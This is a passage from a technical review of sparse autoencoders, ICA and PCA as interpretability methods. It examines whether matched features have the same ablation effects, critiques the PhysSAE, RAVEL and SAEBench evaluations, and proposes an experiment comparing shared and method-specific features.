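Comparisons that apply several methods to the same activations rarely sort the features by kind. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest. It introduces an SAE with separate groups of high-level and low-level features, and compares it with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The paper plots the features' activity on exam questions as two-dimensional maps in which similar tokens lie close together. Tokens grouped by subject and by question on the map for the high-level features, but mainly by part of speech on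 the maps for the low-level features and the two other SAEs. This suggests that the type of SAE affects which kinds of feature it tends to learn, but a map of overall activity can't show how many features of each kind an SAE contains.

The evidence therefore supports the claims that broad features become more common with depth within ICA and that language-specific features are mostly in the middle and late layers of the models tested. It is too weak to show that ICA finds more broad features than an SAE at a given layer. The ERF offers a fairly easy way to test that, because its rule that a feature must return to the 15 strongest on its token works for both SAE features and ICA components. Researchers could compute the ERF for both methods at every layer of one model and fill in the local and broad parts of the table without human labels.

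## Whether shared and method-specific features do different work in the model

A feature's kind describes which inputs activate it and its layer describes where it appears, but neither shows whether the model relies on it. A direction that PCA, ICA and an SAE all return could matter less to the model's output than one that only ICA returns. To find out, researchers have to intervene on these directions while the model runs.

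### Why similar directions can have different effects

To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation at every token and run the remaining layers on the result. If the feature has strength z and direction d, and g stands for the remaining layers, the effect is

δ = g(x − z d) − g(x).

Two features with almost the same direction may be active on different tokens or at different strengths, in which case their effects will also differ. Even if their strengths always match, later layers may respond mainly to the small part in which the directions differ. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. If the next layer reads activations along (0.1, 1), removing one unit along the first direction changes its reading by 0.10, while removing one unit along the second changes it by 0.38.

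Features with different directions can also have the same effect on the model. If the next layer depends only on the activation's component along (1, 1), removing one unit along (1, 0) has exactly the same effect as removing one unit along (0, 1), although these directions are perpendicular. Matching features by direction can therefore overstate or understate how similar two dictionaries are in their features' effects on the model.

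### Carrying an ablation from one SAE to another

Li measured how often matched features have the same effect in two twelve-layer models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of four settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li then compared each sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 pairs per setting (5 × 128 × 4).

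For each pair, Li ablated one feature and recorded the change δ in every vector of the model's final output, then ablated its match and recorded the change δ′. Over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training,

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

A pair passes this output test if the error is at most 0.25, the same limit that Li uses for the features' contributions. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much just passes. A match that changes the output by the right amount but in a perpendicular direction has an error of 2.

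| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that pass | Share of all pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 59% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 80% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 89% | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 79% | 41% |

Almost all the pairs that passed had high cosines, but a high cosine did not guarantee a pass. Of the thousands of pairs with a lower cosine, only three passed, all at layer 11 of DINOv2 with the larger dictionary. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with high cosines failed. Counting shared features at the usual threshold would include all 208 pairs, even though ablating one feature of such a pair is a poor substitute for ablating the other.

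The controls indicate that pairs are unlikely to pass by accident. No pair passed when Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Only one pair passed with surrogate SAEs, which were trained on artificial activations with matching covariance, across the three settings where Li used them. None of the 640 pairs from the copies with reassigned encoders passed, although their decoder cosines are exactly 1.

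At equal dictionary size, the share of passing pairs in DINOv2 rises from 12 percent at layer 6 to 41 percent at layer 11. Most of the rise comes from better matching, since pairs with high cosines become 2.5 times as common while their chance of passing grows by only a third. Sparsity may explain part of the rise, because the SAEs at layer 6 had 552 active features per token, the most of any test setting. The effects of an ablation also pass through six later layers from layer 6, but only one from layer 11. Two layers are too few to establish a trend, and Li used the layer 11 setting with 6,144 features to develop the test. Halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised the share from 41 to 70 percent, so dictionary size matters about as much as depth here.

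Li also tested whether researchers could skip the slow step of running the later layers. Calculated at the edited layer alone, the combined measure of direction, timing and strength mispredicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three test settings, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. Li added the combined measure after seeing the main results, but it also did better on a new sample of features. At layer 6, it took about a hundredth of a second per pair on top of the work both tests share, while the output test took more than a second.

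So when matched features had different effects, they had usually already added different vectors at the edited layer. Later layers rarely magnified a small difference, as they did in the example with (0.96, 0.28). In one pair where they did, the error grew from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images that were not used to select the pair.

Feature splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. In every test setting, Li's weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE rescued at most 11 of the pairs with lower cosines. But this result doesn't rule out a shared subspace. If two SAEs represent the same plane with different pairs of directions, fixed weights generally can't turn the contributions of one pair into those of the other. Ablating all the features in the plane together would test that explanation better.

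Both SAEs in each pair are of the same type, so these experiments measure the effect of the seed, not of the method. The output test would work equally well for an SAE and ICA if researchers expressed both contributions in the model's own coordinates.

### Concentrated effects in physics networks

*PhysSAE* makes the stronger claim that the effects of ablation can be stable even when the features are not. Its networks take a position and a time as input and predict the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature of a rod as heat spreads along it. The study covers six equations, with three networks per equation and three SAEs per network.

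After one-to-one matching, the SAEs' features had an average cosine between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1.5 percent had a match above 0.7. The best of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would reach about 0.27, so these dictionaries have little in common beyond chance.

The study measures how concentrated an ablation's effect is by calculating the smallest share of positions and times that contains 80 percent of the change in the output. It reports that this share varies little between seeds and concludes that concentrated effects belong to the network, not to a particular SAE. But the measure ignores where an effect falls, so two ablations that change opposite ends of the rod can get the same score. The comparison is also between networks with different seeds. Each network has three SAEs, but the ablations use only one of them, so the comparison can't show whether another SAE's features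 would have the same effects.

The reported variation is also uncertain. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results it refers to list values from 0.11 to 0.33. Those values may also include differences between the physical quantities that the features track.

The choice of layer limits what the ablation can show. Only a linear step W separates the last hidden layer from the output, so the change in the output at position x and time t is

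Δu(x, t) = z(x, t) × (W d).

The factor in brackets is the same everywhere, so the output changes exactly where the feature is active, in proportion to how strongly it is active. The feature's direction affects only the overall size of the change. A researcher could use the feature's activations to calculate how concentrated the effect is, without intervening on the model.

In the study, 80 percent of the effect fell within an average of 32 percent of positions and times for SAE features, compared with 59 percent for both PCA and ICA components. This difference probably follows from how the methods calculate strengths, since PCA and ICA scores are rarely exactly zero. It doesn't show that SAE features are closer to the units the network uses.

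The study also compares each feature that tracks a physical quantity with ten control features of similar average strength. It defines the difference so that a positive value means the controls have more concentrated effects. The difference is positive for four of the six equations, but the study presents this as a success. A direct test of the main claim would be to ablate the corresponding feature from each of a network's three SAEs and compare the changes in the output point by point.

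### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

RAVEL, the 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether a method can isolate one property of a person, place or thing. For example, while Llama 2 7B processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace the features for "continent" with the values they have when it processes "Tokyo is a large city". The model should answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

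The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly. The Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is

(Cause + Isolation) / 2.

Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best result for each method. The following scores are for people, places and things that the methods had not seen in training:

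| Method | How it chooses the features to replace | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Replaces everything | 40.5% |
| PCA | A classifier selects components | 39.5% |
| SAE | A classifier selects features | 48.6% |
| Distributed alignment search | Learns a subspace whose replacement changes the attribute | 56.5% |
| Multi-task version | Also learns to leave the other attributes alone | 60.1% |

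The SAE scored nine points higher than PCA, but neither score is impressive. On questions the model already answers correctly, an intervention that did nothing would score 50 percent overall, with a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 100 percent. The average alone may therefore not show whether a method changes too much or too little.

The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it reconstructs activations with some error, while the other methods in the comparison can convert activations into features and back without loss. Its score therefore reflects both the quality of its features and the damage from its reconstruction error.

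The methods that did best had an advantage, because they were trained on examples of the desired interventions. But all five supervised methods in the study, including these, had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Since the methods have different objectives, this shared difficulty may reflect how the model stores the attributes. It could also reflect the examples, because a city's country nearly determines its language.

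A supervised dictionary takes this use of labels further. Researchers decide which properties a task requires and use labelled examples to construct a direction for each. As Chanin notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Makelov, Lange and Nanda built such dictionaries in 2024 for sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, as a stand-in for the unknown true features. SAE features can then be compared with a definite set of directions, but a feature with no counterpart in that set may be an artefact or may represent a property the researchers overlooked.

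Supervised methods have also done better in more recent comparisons. Chanin cites two from 2025, in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and SAE features were worse than differences of means at steering a model. These tasks specify the concept in advance, so they don't test an SAE's main advantage, its ability to extract features nobody has labelled.

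### Several kinds of SAE on eight tests

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of SAE on eight measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs on two models and drew their main conclusions from those with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures, mainly with 40 to 200 active features per token:

- absorption, where narrow features leave gaps in broader ones;
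- sparse probing, which predicts labelled concepts from a few features;
- RAVEL;
- targeted probe perturbation;
- spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on, say, gender when it should predict profession, and tests whether removing a few gender features corrects it.

At equal sparsity, however, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher who judged SAEs by reconstruction alone would have ranked a different architecture first. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on the model, since they did not perform best at spurious correlation removal in Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that this smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

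Of the five tests, only RAVEL measures how an intervention changes the model's own answers. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal remove features, but they measure the effect on a separate classifier, without running the model's later layers. A classifier can rely on information that the model ignores, so these two tests don't measure what the model uses.

SAEBench's version of RAVEL also differs from the original in that it trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, whereas Huang and colleagues used a classifier. With this version, Chanin obtained an overall score of 70.6 percent for a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The Cause score was 67.6 percent, which implies an Isolation score of about 74 percent. The overall score is well above the 50 percent for doing nothing. But the model and the way of choosing features both changed, so we can't attribute the improvement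 over 48.6 percent to better SAEs.

Further evaluations for version 1.0 of the benchmark changed some of the earlier findings, according to a March 2025 update to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the post that introduced a test version.

### Whether the benchmark scores are reliable

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its tests in 2026 and recommends that researchers stop using targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Two of Matryoshka's five wins depend on these tests.

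One problem is that scores can vary between runs of the same test. Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times, changing only the test's random seed. The SAE averaged 0.094 on targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. For RAVEL's overall score, a difference of 0.004 was enough. ICA's lead in targeted probe perturbation therefore needs repeated evaluations to confirm it.

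With 500 features removed, scores on both tests also fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin then used artificial activations with known features to compare trained SAEs with a perfect dictionary made from the true directions and strengths. With ten features removed, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, and scores on targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions.

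Sparse probing was more reliable, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. In the artificial case, its scores generally rose as SAEs recovered the true directions better. But the tests were poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed.

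In the original benchmark paper, Karvonen and colleagues partly address the problem of noise by recommending that SAEs be compared at many levels of sparsity, so that a conclusion doesn't depend on one noisy score. They also report that hierarchical SAEs led by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and spurious correlation removal. That margin is larger than the noise Chanin measured for spurious correlation removal with ten features removed. However, a test that ranks a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones would still be flawed even if repetition reduced its noise.

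The audit has limits, starting with its artificial activations, which come from a benchmark that Chanin helped to create and consist of sparse, linear features that real models may not have. Scores on the spurious correlation removal test also correlated with an SAE's true quality at anywhere from 0.90 to −0.10, depending on the variant of the artificial model, so the test may work in some circumstances. RAVEL was repeatable, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

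The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker than their lead on five of eight measures suggests, but RAVEL and sparse probing still support it, as does absorption, which the audit did not cover. None of these scores shows whether shared and method-specific features do different work, because each is a single number for the whole dictionary, which includes both groups.

### Separating shared from method-specific features

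Some evidence suggests that shared features matter more. In GPT-2, masking stable features does far more damage than masking unstable ones. Li found a similar pattern at layer 6 of DINOv2. In every SAE, the features that passed the output test with their matches in all four other SAEs reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. But both studies compare runs of one method with different random seeds, and features that recur may matter more because they are stronger or more frequent. An experiment on shared and method-specific features would have to control for strength and frequency.

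One could start by running an SAE and ICA five times each on the same layer of a language model, using the same text. Among SAE features that recur in the other SAE runs, those with a match in every ICA run count as shared, and those with no match in any ICA run count as method-specific. Features that don't recur form a separate group. One would sort the ICA components the same way.

A feature should count as unmatched only if neither its direction nor its activations resemble those of any feature in the other dictionary. Under a rule based on direction alone, the ICA and SAE features for "after" in GPT-2 would count as method-specific. For shared features, the output test can confirm that removing either version has the same effect.

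Researchers should match each method-specific feature with a shared feature from the same dictionary that has nearly the same firing rate and average squared strength when active. Stable GPT-2 features, for example, are active 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, which alone would make the average damage from ablating one 2.4 times as large. Strength matters even more, because the damage from small ablations grows roughly with the square of the strength. A feature twice as strong would therefore appear about four times as important, even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. Some features will have no suitable match, and researchers should report how many they leave out.

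ICA components need a cutoff before this step. Researchers could split each one by sign and ablate each half only on the tokens where it is strongest.

**Measure the damage where the feature is active.** If p(v) is the model's original probability for the next token v, and q(v) is the probability after the ablation, the damage on one token is

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

summed over the whole vocabulary. The value is 0 if the prediction doesn't change. Averaging it only over tokens that activate the feature keeps rare features from being diluted, as they were in the masking test.

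**Compare with random directions.** On the same tokens, researchers subtract a random direction u at the feature's own strength, so that x becomes x − z u. They should draw u from a bell curve with the covariance of the real activations, since a model may be more sensitive to directions along which its activations normally vary. Removing a feature also tends to shorten an activation, while subtracting a random direction tends to lengthen it. Rescaling both results to the original length removes this difference. The quantity to compare is then

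relative effect = damage from the feature / average damage from random directions.

Researchers can try to reproduce each method-specific feature's effect by adapting Li's search for up to eight replacement features in the other dictionary. They would look for a group that, when removed together, changes the output in the same way, including on new texts.

A few hundred pairs would probably be enough. If the logarithm of the ratio between partners' relative effects has a standard deviation of 1, about 240 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a typical difference of 20 percent. The experiment also needs a case with a known answer, such as a subspace that reliably changes which continent the model assigns to a city in RAVEL. If ablating that subspace has no measurable effect, the procedure is not sensitive enough to judge single features.

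| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Shared features do more damage than random directions, but method-specific ones don't | Most method-specific features are artefacts or track information the model doesn't use |
| Both do more damage, and the other dictionary reproduces the method-specific effects | The methods divide the same structure differently |
| Both do more damage, and the other dictionary can't reproduce the method-specific effects | Each method misses features that the model uses |
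| Method-specific features do more damage than shared ones | The methods agree mainly on patterns that are prominent in the text but less important to the model |
| Neither does more damage than random directions | Other parts of the activation may carry the same information, so single ablations can't settle the question |

Each group may well contain both features with strong effects and features with weak ones, and an average could then mislead. If a tenth of the method-specific features did twenty times as much damage as random directions and the rest did the same damage as random directions, the average for the group would be 2.9 times the random level. Researchers should therefore report the whole distribution and repeat the measurement for the strongest features on new text.
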